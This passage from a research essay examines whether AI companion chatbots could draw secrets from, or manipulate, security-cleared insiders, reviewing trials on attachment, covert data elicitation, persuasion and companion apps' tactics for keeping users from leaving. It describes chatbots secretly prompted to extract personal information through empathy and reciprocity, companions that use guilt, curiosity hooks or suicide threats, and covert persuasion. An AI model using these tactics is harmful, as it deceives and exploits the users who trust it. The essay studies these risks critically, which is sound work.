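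The largest of these trials, by Kirk and colleagues, provides the best evidence that a chatbot's design can cause attachment. They adjusted the internal activity of an openly available language model to make it warmer or colder by a chosen amount. They assigned each of 2,028 British adults, a representative sample of the population, to one of five versions for a short conversation every weekday for four weeks. The following differences are between people who used the warm versions and people who used the cold ones, on scales from 0 to 100.

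| Measure | Higher with the warm versions by |
|---|---|
| Sadness when conversations end | 6.0 points |
| Feeling understood and connected | 10.3 points |
| Reliance on the AI between sessions | 2.7 points |
| Comfort with sharing personal information | 2.5 points |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | 5.8 points |

At the end, 44% of participants chose to say goodbye. Some were no doubt just being polite, but the odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high as in a separate group who had talked to the AI only once, and those who said goodbye reported much more sadness about parting.

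Enjoyment and attachment moved in different directions. In the first session, participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth the difference was only four. Sadness at parting rose over the month in every group, and fastest among people with the warm versions. For 23% of participants, the wish to continue grew while their enjoyment declined, which the researchers call a sign of dependency formation. That label is stronger than the evidence. The classification is based on whether people's ratings rose or fell over four weeks, which doesn't show that they would have struggled to stop, and it includes people who had a cold chatbot. Warmth did make this pattern more common, by about one extra person for every 23 who received a warm version instead of a cold one.

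The two largest trials compared personal conversation with different things, and their results seem to conflict. In Kirk's trial, participants who discussed emotional subjects relied on the AI more than those who debated British politics. In Fang's, participants who followed personal prompts became slightly less dependent than those who could talk about anything, including their private lives.

All these trials gave people a chatbot they had not sought out, usually for a few minutes a day. Participants in the OpenAI and MIT trial averaged just over five minutes a day, while Character.AI's chief executive claims its users spend 80. The trials therefore probably underestimate attachment among people who choose a companion and keep it for years.

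### Relief from loneliness

Many people keep a companion because it helps them. In earlier experiments by De Freitas and colleagues, talking to one relieved loneliness about as much as talking to a stranger, and more than watching YouTube or writing a journal, mainly because people felt heard. The relief returned each day over a week of use but didn't build up. A random person may still do better. Li and colleagues had people text daily with either a supportive chatbot or a human peer, and the peer reduced loneliness more, although De Freitas points out that the human pairs had first met briefly in person. For a few users the benefit may be far greater, since 3% of Replika users in one study said the app had helped stop them from killing themselves.

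Longer studies are less encouraging. In Kirk's trial, a month with a warm chatbot made no measurable difference to people's emotional or social health. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later, when 331 were still using chatbots. Sustained companionship predicted lower well-being, apparently because people had less contact with others. But the study can't rule out that unhappy people kept their companions for longer, and nearly two-thirds of the original group had dropped out.

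In a trial from November 2026, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues had 625 regular ChatGPT users give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Loneliness fell by a tenth of a standard deviation more in the two-week group, which also saw more people face to face. But 84% of participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, so the result probably has more to do with asking colleagues for help than with losing an AI companion. The trial also accepted only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, and anyone deeply attached to a chatbot might well have refused.

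### What people on one forum report

The largest collection of accounts from people who have fallen in love with a chatbot comes from r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a Reddit forum with more than 27,000 members. *My Boyfriend is AI* (Pataranutaporn, Albrecht et al., 2025) analysed 1,506 of its posts. Some members wear wedding rings for their AI companions, and one took on 13-hour shifts to pay for access to the model their companion had run on.

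About 10% of posts described a relationship that began unintentionally through some other use, most often work or a practical task, while 6.5% described a deliberate search for a companion. More than a third of posts mentioned ChatGPT as the partner's platform, compared with 1.6% for Replika. An official who would never download a companion app could still end up in such a relationship after months of using ChatGPT to improve their emails. Not all members are isolated. One wrote, "I'm not lonely. I have a family, hobbies, social connections".

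A quarter of posts described a clear overall benefit, and 3% described a clear overall harm. Reduced loneliness appeared in 12% of posts, emotional dependency in 9.5%, and privacy concerns in fewer than 1%.

These percentages can't show how common attachment is among chatbot users. They count posts rather than people, and Reddit supplied only the top-ranked posts, which probably favour dramatic or popular stories. The forum exists to support AI relationships, so people who became bored or ashamed have little reason to write there. A language model sorted the posts into categories, and its labels had only moderate agreement with a second model's. The paper's figure of 72% for single users, for example, includes everyone who didn't mention a partner. The forum is good evidence that some people become deeply attached, but it would look much the same whether one chatbot user in ten felt this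 way or one in 10,000.

### When a companion changes or disappears

Losing a companion is a natural test of attachment, because separation distress is one of attachment's four markers. In 2023 Replika's operator removed erotic roleplay from the app, and many users felt that their companion had lost its personality. In 2025 OpenAI replaced its model GPT-4o with GPT-5, then brought the older model back. De Freitas and colleagues compared Reddit posts from before and after each change. Users expressed more sadness and longing for the old version after both changes, but the reaction was stronger among Replika users.

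Anger at losing a paid product could explain some of this. To check, the researchers asked active Replika users how they would feel about losing various things. Users expected to be about as disappointed at losing their companion as at losing a favourite app, brand or car, but they expected to mourn the companion more. Only a beloved pet ranked higher. They also rated the companion as closer to them than anyone except a family member, whereas ChatGPT users in a similar study rated the chatbot below every human relationship. This suggests that most ChatGPT users are not attached to it, even if some are devoted.

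*The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* describes two further cases. Liao and colleagues studied 1,482 social media posts from the #Keep4o campaign and found users mourning GPT-4o's personality rather than its abilities, which GPT-5 exceeded. After the companion service Soulmate closed, most of the users Banks studied described the closure as a death, and some tried to recreate their companions elsewhere. *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026) proposes that an update feels like a bereavement when it simultaneously changes several of the traits by which a user recognises the companion. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) reports that no platform had deliberately designed a way for these relationships to end.

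Some users react to the loss of a chatbot much as they would to the loss of someone close. This evidence doesn't show how many users grieve, because people who don't care about an update rarely post about it.

### How common attachment is

The best general figures on use come from the survey Kirk and colleagues gave their British participants before the trial. In the previous year, 33% had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support. Eight per cent did so weekly and 4% daily, mostly with general-purpose chatbots.

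Common Sense Media counts 52% of American teenagers as regular users of AI companions, meaning that they talk to one at least a few times a month. That is a low threshold for calling it a relationship. Preferring a chatbot to people is a slightly better sign of attachment. *AI companionship I psychological impacts* cites a survey of almost 3,000 people in which 21% of those who chatted with AI as a romantic partner preferred it to communicating with a real person.

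None of these figures measures attachment, so the one in ten in the earlier invented example is still a guess. The true share probably differs a great deal between people who open ChatGPT for recipes and people who pay for Replika.

### Insiders, and whether secrecy draws them in

These studies sampled the general public or companion users, and none focused on soldiers, officials with clearances or employees of AI companies. In an essay on companions and national security, Guillory, Borsky and Guingrich imagine an applicant for a high-level clearance who openly tells investigators about being in love with a chatbot. They ask whether this makes the applicant a counterintelligence threat, but give no figures on how often investigators see such cases.

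Figures for the general public don't apply directly to insiders, who differ from the public in ways that could make attachment more or less likely. One difference is age. In Kirk's survey, the odds of using AI for companionship fell by about 2% with each year of age, so a 55-year-old had a little over half the odds of a 25-year-old. That is a smaller difference than the youthful image of companion apps suggests. But older participants in Fang's trial were slightly more likely to be emotionally dependent at the end of the month, so older people may be less likely to start using AI for companionship but no less likely to become dependent if they do.

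Governments vet people who handle secrets and train them in security, which should lower the risk, although Slater had completed seven security courses. Staff in secure buildings often have to leave their phones outside, but a soldier on a long deployment may have more empty evenings than most people. Employees of AI companies could be more exposed than other insiders because they often use AI all day, and heavy AI users in Kirk's survey were 11 times as likely as others to have sought companionship from it. These employees also understand better than most people how a chatbot produces its replies, but Freire and colleagues give reasons to doubt that this protects them much.

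The first premise can hold even if few people become attached. If the British figure for daily use held in a workforce of 100,000 people with access to secrets, 4,000 would turn to AI for company or support every day. If the true rate were a tenth of that, 400 would. Only some of these people would be attached, but it would be surprising if none were.

If Campbell is right that secrecy makes companions more attractive, the number would be higher. The idea is plausible because a chatbot, unlike a partner, is never hurt when someone won't explain a terrible day. Guingrich and Graziano's trial offers a little evidence for it. People who began the trial with a strong wish for company or support saw Replika as more human-like, while people who were merely lonely did not. Secrecy could leave someone with a full social life still wanting to be heard.

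But people with clearances have colleagues who know the same secrets, and the rule that stops them from telling a spouse also applies to a chatbot. Those who take the rule seriously may avoid companions altogether. A more cautious version of Campbell's idea is that people with clearances would tell a companion about the strain of their work but not about the work itself.

Researchers could test this by surveying cleared and uncleared employees of the same organisation, matched for age, hours and family life, and measuring both their use of AI companions and their separation distress. It would be better to follow recruits from before they receive a clearance until a year or two afterwards, to see whether their use rises once they have secrets to keep. If Campbell is right, the increase should be largest among recruits who can tell their families the least about their work.

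People who fear for their security clearance might not answer questions about attachment honestly. Researchers could give half the respondents a list of four harmless statements and the other half the same list plus a fifth, such as "I would be upset to lose an AI I talk to". Respondents report only how many statements are true of them, and the difference between the two averages estimates the share who are attached without identifying anyone. The method is imprecise, so it would require thousands of respondents. An agency would also have to agree to the survey.

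## How a companion could draw out secrets

An attached user interests an intelligence service only if the conversations contain something worth knowing. The second premise is that attachment makes people more likely to disclose and comply. Disclosure is easier to study than compliance, because researchers can count what people tell a chatbot.

### Volunteering, elicitation and inference

A fact can reach the controller in three ways. The user may volunteer it, as when an engineer comes home furious and types that the new chip has failed its tests again. The companion may draw it out, for example by asking the engineer what keeps going wrong at work. Or someone may infer it from remarks that seem harmless on their own.

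Anyone who can read the conversations can collect the facts that users volunteer and infer others from the rest. Elicitation also requires control over what the companion says. Security training probably helps most against elicitation, because employees learn to notice people who ask too much about their work. It helps less against inference, because the user never says anything that feels like a secret.

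An army captain who is careful never to discuss operations with her companion could still reveal a coming deployment. In early April she might ask for advice on falling asleep because she is trying to go to bed an hour earlier every night. A week later she might be upset about losing the deposit on a family holiday in May, and then complain about her new posting to an air-defence battery where she knows nobody. Travellers often shift their sleep this way before flying east, the lost deposit suggests she will be away in May, and the posting identifies her unit. An analyst who saw all three remarks could guess that the battery was about to go overseas.

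To estimate how likely the guess is to be right, suppose that a battery like hers has a one in 50 chance of deploying that spring, and that each of her three remarks is five times as common among soldiers who are about to deploy as among those who are not. If the remarks are independent clues, they multiply the odds by 125, from 1:49 to 125:49, which is a probability of about 72%. But the clues aren't independent, because a new job with early shifts could also explain both the sleep and the holiday, so the true figure would be lower. The analyst could be more confident with several users from the same battery. If four of them cancelled holidays in the same fortnight, early shifts would no longer be a convincing explanation.

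*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) points out that disclosures spread over many conversations reveal someone's relationships, insecurities and recurring worries. A safety filter that checks one reply at a time could approve every message and miss how much they reveal together.

### The trial with 502 people

The best evidence on elicitation comes from a randomised trial reported in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recruited 502 paid participants through the website Prolific and assigned each to one of 12 chatbots. Nearly all the participants had used ChatGPT before. The researchers told them only that the study was about people's experience of a chatbot, and revealed its real purpose afterwards. Participants could talk about whatever they liked.

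Each of the 12 chatbots paired one of four system prompts with one of three freely available language models. The models were Mistral 7B, with about 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), and two versions of Meta's Llama 3, with 8 billion and 70 billion. The benign prompt was an instruction simply to chat, and the other three were instructions to collect personal information in different ways.

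To measure disclosure, the researchers listed 103 categories of personal information, from names and ages to health conditions and credit card numbers. Another language model counted every such detail in each conversation. A researcher checked 60 conversations by hand and mostly agreed with its results. The count included both true and false details, so the researchers also asked people whether they had lied. They sampled people who said they had and people who said they hadn't, and compared their answers with Prolific's records where they could. This confirmed that 40 people had given false details.

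| Prompt | What the chatbot did | Personal details collected | Perceived privacy risk | Confirmed cases of false details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Chatted normally | Almost none from most people | Low | 3 |
| Direct | Asked openly for personal information | Most, about equal with user-benefit | Higher than benign or reciprocal | 16 |
| User-benefit | Helped with the user's request, then asked | Most, about equal with direct | Higher than benign or reciprocal | 17 |
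| Reciprocal | Helped, offered empathy and stories about other people, then asked | More than benign, fewer than the other two | Lowest of the three that asked | 4 |

People most often gave their age, hobbies and country, followed by their gender, nationality and job title. They disclosed health conditions and income less often. Job title is one of the first things a recruiter wants to know, even though it is not really a secret.

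The researchers also tested whether a chatbot was needed to draw out personal details. They gave 50 other people an optional form that asked for them in exchange for a more personalised chat. Only 12 entered anything, and the three who completed the form all gave false information, but more than 90% of the people who talked to the prying chatbots revealed something. With the larger Llama model, participants answered 84% of the personal questions from the user-benefit version and 88% of those from the reciprocal one. The answers were also more detailed. One participant who asked for honeymoon advice ended up explaining that their mother opposed the marriage.

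Zhan and colleagues call the reciprocal strategy the most effective, although it collected fewer details than the direct and user-benefit strategies. They rate it highest because people trusted it as much as the benign chatbot and were about as unlikely to report lying to it. People who talked to the direct version expressed discomfort in a third of conversations, and one felt they were "being interrogated". Nobody expressed discomfort about the reciprocal version's questions, though a few thought its stories were inauthentic.

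For an intelligence service, a target's trust and truthfulness probably matter more than the number of details they reveal. A target who feels interrogated may lie, leave or tell a security officer, while one who feels comfortable will keep coming back. The reciprocal strategy is also the closest to how an ordinary companion behaves, because people go to companions for sympathy. A user therefore couldn't recognise a hostile companion by its manner.

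The trial can't show which part of the reciprocal strategy worked, because the prompt combined empathy, stories, reassurance about confidentiality and a promise not to judge. Psychologists usually mean something narrower by reciprocity. *Personally speaking*, a 2026 paper on conversational assistants, defines it as answering a disclosure with an equally intimate one. Evidence that this works for chatbots is mixed. *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?* cites one study in which a chatbot that talked about itself encouraged people to share deeper thoughts over time, and another in which even deeply personal disclosures from a chatbot failed to create intimacy.

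The choice of model had a smaller effect. The larger Llama collected more details than either small model. Users didn't see it as a greater privacy risk, although they thought its requests for information were excessive. Mistral collected the least, partly because its personal questions often stopped after the first few exchanges.

King's College London's press release on the trial, *AI Chatbots can be exploited to extract more personal information* (2025), says that malicious chatbots can get people to reveal "up to 12.5 times more" of their personal information. The release gives no calculation, and the figure doesn't appear in the text of the paper, which concentrates on whether the differences were statistically significant. The figure presumably compares one of the malicious chatbots with the benign one. Most people told the benign chatbot almost nothing, so even a modest number of details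 would produce a large ratio. Five details against 0.4 gives the same ratio as 50 against four, so the figure doesn't show how much people revealed.

Each participant had only one session with an unfamiliar chatbot, so the trial did not test the effect of an established relationship. The models are also old and small by the standards of late 2026. A newer one would probably judge better when to ask for information, but it might also be more likely to refuse the task. The trial differs most from the security argument in the kind of information involved. Participants had no duty to hide their age or hobbies and did not risk prison by mentioning them. The trial shows that a chatbot with a hidden purpose can collect ordinary personal facts without alarming people, but it does not show that one can obtain guarded secrets.

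### Asking for a particular kind of fact

Intelligence services often want specific information. In *Power of Words*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025) tested whether chatbots could covertly obtain a chosen type of personal information while helping 84 Chinese adults, mostly in their twenties, with study, work or everyday tasks. All the chatbots had this hidden aim, but only some used special conversational strategies to achieve it. Those chatbots obtained at least one fact of the chosen type in 61.7% of conversations, compared with 20.2% for the others. The paper also gives the baseline as 32.7%, so the strategies may have tripled the success rate or almost doubled it.

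Success depended heavily on the type of information. The chatbot got a fact about the user's lifestyle in 98% of the conversations where it tried to, and information that could authenticate a person in 44%. One user recognised the risk when the chatbot tried to get an ID number, and took a countermeasure. Participants generally thought the chatbot needed their answers to give good advice, and they rated the probing versions as more empathetic and trustworthy. The researchers didn't check whether the facts were true, although participants said afterwards that they had given genuine information.

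The chatbot obtained more of the targeted facts when users asked for help with work than when they asked about daily life. This is a concern for employers because such a request gives the chatbot a good reason to ask about the user's work.

### Whether people tell machines more than they tell humans

People may find a machine easier to confide in because it can't think less of them. Recent studies support this only in part. Almost all the people interviewed for *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026) said they shared more when a chatbot seemed empathetic, and some had told one about grief or trauma. A few avoided voice conversations because they thought it was too easy to get absorbed and let something slip. But these are people's own explanations of their behavior, and the interviews didn't compare chatbots with human listeners.

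Alsaad, Alanezi and colleagues (2026), in *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?*, asked 373 people to imagine a mental health consultation that ended with a question about seeing or hearing things that others don't. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, people were most willing to open up to a doctor in person, with an average score of 4.78, compared with 4.23 for a doctor in an online chat and 3.85 for a chatbot. The difference between the two online versions wasn't statistically significant, and many people in the online doctor group thought they had been chatting with a machine. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people open up more in person than that they distrust machines. It also measured what people thought they would say in an imagined consultation, which may differ from what they would tell a companion.

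People may also say more during a conversation than they would choose to leave on record. In *Disclose with Care* (2026), an experiment with 188 people, a chatbot interviewed participants about a sensitive topic. Some could then edit their transcripts with help from an AI, which reduced identifying information without making the interviews less useful. Companion users rarely get a chance to reconsider what they have shared in this way.

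People hold back somewhat when they know the listener is an AI. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026), 492 German students exchanged answers to personal questions for 15 minutes with a partner they couldn't see. The answers they received came either from other students or from an older Google model playing invented students. When the questions were emotional and participants believed their partner was human, they felt closer to the AI than to the real students, apparently because the AI revealed more about its invented life. Participants told that their partner was an AI wrote shorter replies and felt less close, but they still felt some closeness. Companion users have chosen to talk to an AI, so knowing that it is one may put them off less than it did these students.

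A survey about sexual-health chatbots, *Chatbot-assisted self-assessment (CASA)*, found that people were more comfortable giving a chatbot sensitive health information than details that identified them. Withholding identifying details offers less protection with a companion, because the operator may already know from the account who the user is.

These results make sense if people keep quiet for different reasons. A listener that can't judge should help when the reason is shame, but a machine may be worse than a person when the reason is fear of what will happen to the record. An insider protects a classified file out of duty and fear of prison, and a sympathetic chatbot removes neither. But shame may well stop the same insider from telling anyone about a gambling debt.

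### Whether disclosure grows with the relationship

Most of these experiments lasted less than an hour, but some users keep a companion for years. *Memory-Driven Self-Disclosure and Relational Turning Points* (Sumida, Saeki and colleagues, 2026) followed 24 university students who talked to a voice AI for about five minutes a day over ten sessions. The AI remembered earlier conversations. Students rated five aspects of the relationship after each session, and only their comfort with disclosure grew reliably, by about 0.7 points on a seven-point scale over the ten sessions. They tended to feel more comfortable disclosing things after a session they had enjoyed or in which they had felt remembered. When the AI forgot the name of one student's cat, the student stopped trying to build a relationship and treated the sessions as speaking practice.

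In the much larger trial by Kirk and colleagues, giving the AI a memory made little difference to attachment. Feeling remembered may matter more than the memory itself, or the result from 24 students may not replicate. Kirk's participants were quite comfortable sharing personal information, averaging 68 out of 100 across all versions of the chatbot, while the other measures of attachment averaged between 42 and 50. Warmth added only 2.5 points to their comfort. The topic made more difference. In the first week, people who discussed emotional subjects were four points more comfortable than those who debated politics, and by the fourth week the gap was nine points.

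A study by Skjuve and colleagues, cited in *Beyond Small Talk* (2026), found that what people told chatbots became more personal over repeated sessions. Users are therefore likely to tell a companion more intimate things as time goes on.

No experiment seems to have shown that attachment itself makes people reveal more. Kirk's trial comes closest. Its warm chatbots increased both attachment and comfort with disclosure, but warmth could have made people more comfortable whether or not they were attached, and the researchers didn't measure what people revealed. Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, surveyed 303 users of Replika and Character.AI and followed some of them for four weeks with a new chatbot. In their statistical model, disclosure leads to attachment, and they didn't test the reverse. Research on human relationships suggests that disclosure and liking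 reinforce each other.

Researchers could test the effect of attachment directly by giving people a warm companion for a month, then switching half of them to a new, equally warm companion with the same stored memories. If attachment matters, those who kept the familiar companion should reveal more when both companions ask the same questions. Researchers could also pay participants to keep an invented piece of information confidential, which would be a little closer to guarding a work secret.

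Passive collection may not depend on the answer, since people in Kirk's trial were fairly comfortable confiding even in the cold chatbots.

### What a recruiter can use without a secret

An obvious objection is that people with clearances have practice at keeping quiet. Many of them say nothing about their work even to a husband or wife whom they trust completely. If they can do that for 20 years, they can presumably do it with an app. Zhan's participants became guarded when a chatbot asked too bluntly about their lives, and an insider should be more guarded still about a weapons programme. Training does sometimes fail, as it did with Slater.

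The objection is fairly convincing for classified information but much weaker for everything else a recruiter wants to know. A case officer looks for access, motives and weaknesses, which don't have to be secret. A complaint about a missed promotion suggests a motive, and a debt suggests what the recruiter could offer. The name of a colleague who is drinking too much gives the recruiter a second person to consider. A run of bad moods may show when to approach the user.

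These are also the subjects people most want to talk about. An employee who would never mention a missile to a spouse probably complains to them about the boss, and may say worse to a companion that always takes the employee's side. In Zhan's trial, some users also revealed personal details about friends and relatives, who had no say in it. An insider who never uses a companion could therefore still appear in the records of a colleague's conversations with one.

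The people who confide most in a companion may also be the ones a recruiter would most want to find. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) found that using a chatbot for companionship was more strongly linked to lower well-being among people who disclosed more to it. This may be because unhappy people seek out companions and tell them more. If so, the most detailed records would tend to be those of users who were already struggling.

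A LinkedIn profile rarely shows who is in debt or no longer on speaking terms with their manager, but a companion's records could. They would also produce many false leads, because such troubles are common and few people who have them become spies.

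## How a companion could change what its user does

A companion's records could help a recruiter choose whom to approach. A companion that did the recruiting itself would have to get its user to act, which is the compliance half of the second premise. Compliance is harder to study than disclosure, because no ethics board would let researchers test whether a chatbot can talk people into serious crimes. Experiments therefore measure small acts and changes of opinion, and the evidence about serious acts comes from court cases.

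### Persuasion, manipulation and coercion

Persuasion gives people reasons they can assess for themselves. Manipulation exploits emotion, weakness or false belief, and coercion threatens to make people worse off if they refuse. Suppose a controller wants an engineer to copy a safety report. The companion could point out that the report describes a real danger to the public, which is persuasion. It could tell the engineer that anyone who truly loved it would help, which is manipulation. Or it could threaten to send their messages to the engineer's husband, which is coercion.

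Many remarks are harder to classify. A friend who says "I'll miss you" is usually telling the truth, and the listener can take the friend's feelings into account. A companion's model doesn't run between messages, so it can't miss the user while they're away. If the remark keeps the user from leaving, it works through a false belief, or through a feeling that persists although the user knows better, which makes it mild manipulation. Warm chatbots may also encourage the false belief. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people used either a warm or a cold chatbot for a month. On a 100-point scale of whether the chatbot was more like a friend than a tool, the warm group's ratings were 14 points higher. Their belief that AI is really conscious was five points higher.

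When a companion recommends a product its operator sells, the same words could be persuasion or manipulation. If the user knows that the operator profits and the companion explains what the product does, the user can weigh the advice as they would a shop assistant's. But if the user thinks a friend is giving disinterested advice, the recommendation depends on a false belief, even if the product is good.

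Encouraging an existing grievance is harder still to judge. An analyst might complain every evening about a missed promotion, and her companion might reply that her managers don't deserve her. The reply may be true, it asks for nothing, and it would feel supportive to her. But the companion has heard only her side and would probably have agreed with a different version too, so its agreement is no evidence that she is right. If the reply works by feeding her anger, it manipulates her even if nobody planned it. A controller who wanted to keep her angry could have the companion send the same reply, but would also decide what it said next.

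A continuing relationship may be riskier than a single conversation. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) argues that an agent that persists and remembers its user can matter to that person emotionally and financially in ways that a one-off exchange can't, and that this exposes companion users in particular to exploitation.

### What companions do when users say goodbye

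The best evidence that companion apps manipulate people comes from how the apps respond when users try to leave. De Freitas and colleagues audited six apps: PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.AI, Chai and Flourish. They ran 200 conversations on each, with GPT-4o playing the user. After four exchanges, the simulated user said goodbye with a phrase from a fixed list, and two people classified the app's reply. No real users took part in the audit, although the researchers call these 1,200 goodbyes "real farewells".

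The apps used at least one of six manipulative tactics in 374 of the 1,200 replies, or 31%. De Freitas and colleagues report 37% because they leave out Flourish, a wellness app that used none of the tactics. They also write "nearly half" in one passage of their discussion, which doesn't match their counts. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai.

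Flourish shows that a companion can let users leave without pressing them to stay. But its owner had less to gain from keeping them, because it is a public benefit corporation and Flourish was the only one of the six apps that sold no premium extras. The audit can't establish why the other apps tried to keep users from leaving. Their operators may have instructed them to, or the models may have learned to do it from romantic fiction or from training that rewarded long conversations.

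The researchers measured the tactics' effects by asking 1,161 American adults to chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then send it a farewell message. The companion replied with either a neutral goodbye or one of five tactics from the audit. Participants could then leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Reply to the goodbye | What the companion does | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Average messages the user then sent in the experiment |
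|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Wishes the user a good day | – | 0.23 |
| Premature exit | Suggests that the user is leaving too soon | 34% | 0.98 |
| Emotional neglect | Claims to need the user | 21% | 0.93 |
| Pressure to respond | Demands an answer | 20% | 1.46 |
| Fear of missing out | Hints that it has one more thing to say | 16% | 3.60 |
| Restraint | Describes physically holding the user back | 13% | 1.59 |
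| Ignoring the goodbye | Carries on as if the user had not said it | 3% | Not tested |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies combined tactics. De Freitas and colleagues describe the largest effect as up to a 14-fold rise in engagement after the goodbye. People who received the hint sent between three and four messages instead of almost none, and stayed for 98 seconds instead of 16.

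The hint worked by making people curious. Enjoyment didn't explain why people stayed. The other tactics made some people angry, and angry people wrote more messages, perhaps to tell the companion off, but their anger didn't make them stay longer. In a review of 250 of the conversations that continued, three-quarters of the participants repeated that they were leaving, and 43% replied politely, as if they didn't want to hurt the companion's feelings.

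Guilt had no detectable effect either, but the researchers had doubted that a 15-minute acquaintance would produce much of it. Someone who has confided in a companion for two years might feel very guilty about leaving. A further experiment with 1,160 adults found that the hint worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after 15, so curiosity evidently doesn't require much familiarity. Attachment takes longer than 15 minutes to form, so we can learn little about it from this comparison.

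In the last experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange that ended with one of the replies. Needy and controlling replies made them more inclined to give up the app and warn others about it, but replies that hinted at something unsaid made no significant difference. Such hints had kept people longest and were among the tactics least likely to drive them away, so a controller who wanted to avoid attention would have good reason to prefer them.

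### Pressure inside real relationships

In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people from seven countries who had chosen their AI companions and begun romantic relationships with them between the ages of 18 and 25. Thirteen also shared parts of their chat histories in a diary. Some used companion apps, and others used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or DeepSeek.

Several participants changed what they did or said to keep a companion happy. One woman's companion became jealous when she mentioned her boyfriend, so she began calling him her "boy best friend". Another woman's companion kept asking whether she really loved him, so she kept swearing that she did. A third woman told her companion that she gave up too easily, and he answered that backing away was smart. She came to trust his judgement more and asked for it more often. The same companion sometimes quarrelled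 with her and blocked her, and she used up her free messages trying to win him back and then had to pay.

The most extreme case involved a Character.AI persona based on a mentally ill character from a novel. It insulted the user and told her not to wear a dress to a party. When she tried to end the relationship, it threatened to kill itself. Such a threat is close to coercion, even though the only life at stake was fictional. The user was frightened, but the relationship ended, and she is now wary of starting another.

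Chen and Hiniker conclude that companions "are designed to" hold on to their users. Their interviews and screenshots are good evidence of what the companions did, but can't establish what the designers intended. They also can't show how common this behavior is, because the participants were volunteers, and the researchers found some of them through their public posts about AI relationships. The pressure doesn't always work, since six of the 16 relationships had ended by the time of the study.

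The farewell experiments show that a single reply can get people to act against an intention they have just announced, even though they don't enjoy doing so. But staying in a chat for another 80 seconds risks almost nothing, breaks no rule and continues what the person was already doing, whereas copying an employer's secret file is a new act that breaks rules and could lead to prison. The experiments give no reason to think that the same reply would get someone to do that.

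The small acts could still lead to larger ones. Case officers ask for something minor, such as a telephone directory, before they ask for secrets, and a user who has lied about a boyfriend to please a companion has done a similar small favour. But no experiment seems to have tested whether companion users who agree to small requests go on to agree to large ones.

### How persuasive chatbots are

AI models are better than highly skilled people at changing opinions in text conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models against ordinary people, professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters had helped choose the topics and prepared for about eight hours. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. On a 100-point scale of agreement, the AI moved people about 13 points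 towards its side, compared with eight for the debaters and seven for the canvassers.

The AI's advantage came mainly from how much information it supplied. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to short, slow messages, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Participants could barely tell which persuaders were making false claims, so a persuader could invent facts with little risk of losing the participants' trust.

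The AI was also better than human canvassers at raising money. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI increased the average donation by 21 pence, compared with seven pence for talking to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity.

Most of these effects faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. About four and a half months after the charity conversations, people who had talked to the AI were no longer measurably more generous when the researchers gave them a new chance to donate. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that 36% to 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. Fading matters less for a companion than for a stranger who gets one conversation, because a companion could repeat its arguments every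 evening.

Changing someone's opinion is also different from getting them to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 14,779 British adults. The AI tried to get most of them to sign a real petition without revealing that aim, while a control group discussed something neutral. Signing meant entering a name and email address on a campaign's website. After about seven minutes of conversation, the persuasive versions raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

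The approaches that changed opinions most differed from those that produced the most signatures. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions, but it raised signing by 16.2 points, the least of the eight strategies in the second experiment. Commitment is one of the principles that Burkett recommends to case officers. Leading people through increasingly specific commitments raised signing by 20.6 points, although two of the other strategies did slightly better. Letting the AI combine all the strategies raised signing by 23.7 points.

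The AI had its largest effects on petition signing among people who already supported the cause. A recruiter might therefore find it easier to push an embittered employee into acting than to make a contented one bitter. But signing a petition takes a minute and carries no real risk, and the researchers leave open whether the results extend to more serious behavior.

### Whether a relationship makes a chatbot more persuasive

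All the persuaders in those experiments were strangers. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) ran the largest test of a familiar AI, reported in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built an AI assistant and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it. During the first four weeks, everyone used an ordinary version, and their average trust in it rose slightly, from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

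For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version secretly instructed to argue against their view of a universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone), but only when the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The others kept the ordinary version, and at the end some of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation about the policy.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation moved them by 0.36. The covert persuasion changed support for a payment of $1,500 a month by one percentage point, which could easily be due to chance, and the open conversation changed it by 21 points. Weekly surveys showed no sign that the covert effect was building up.

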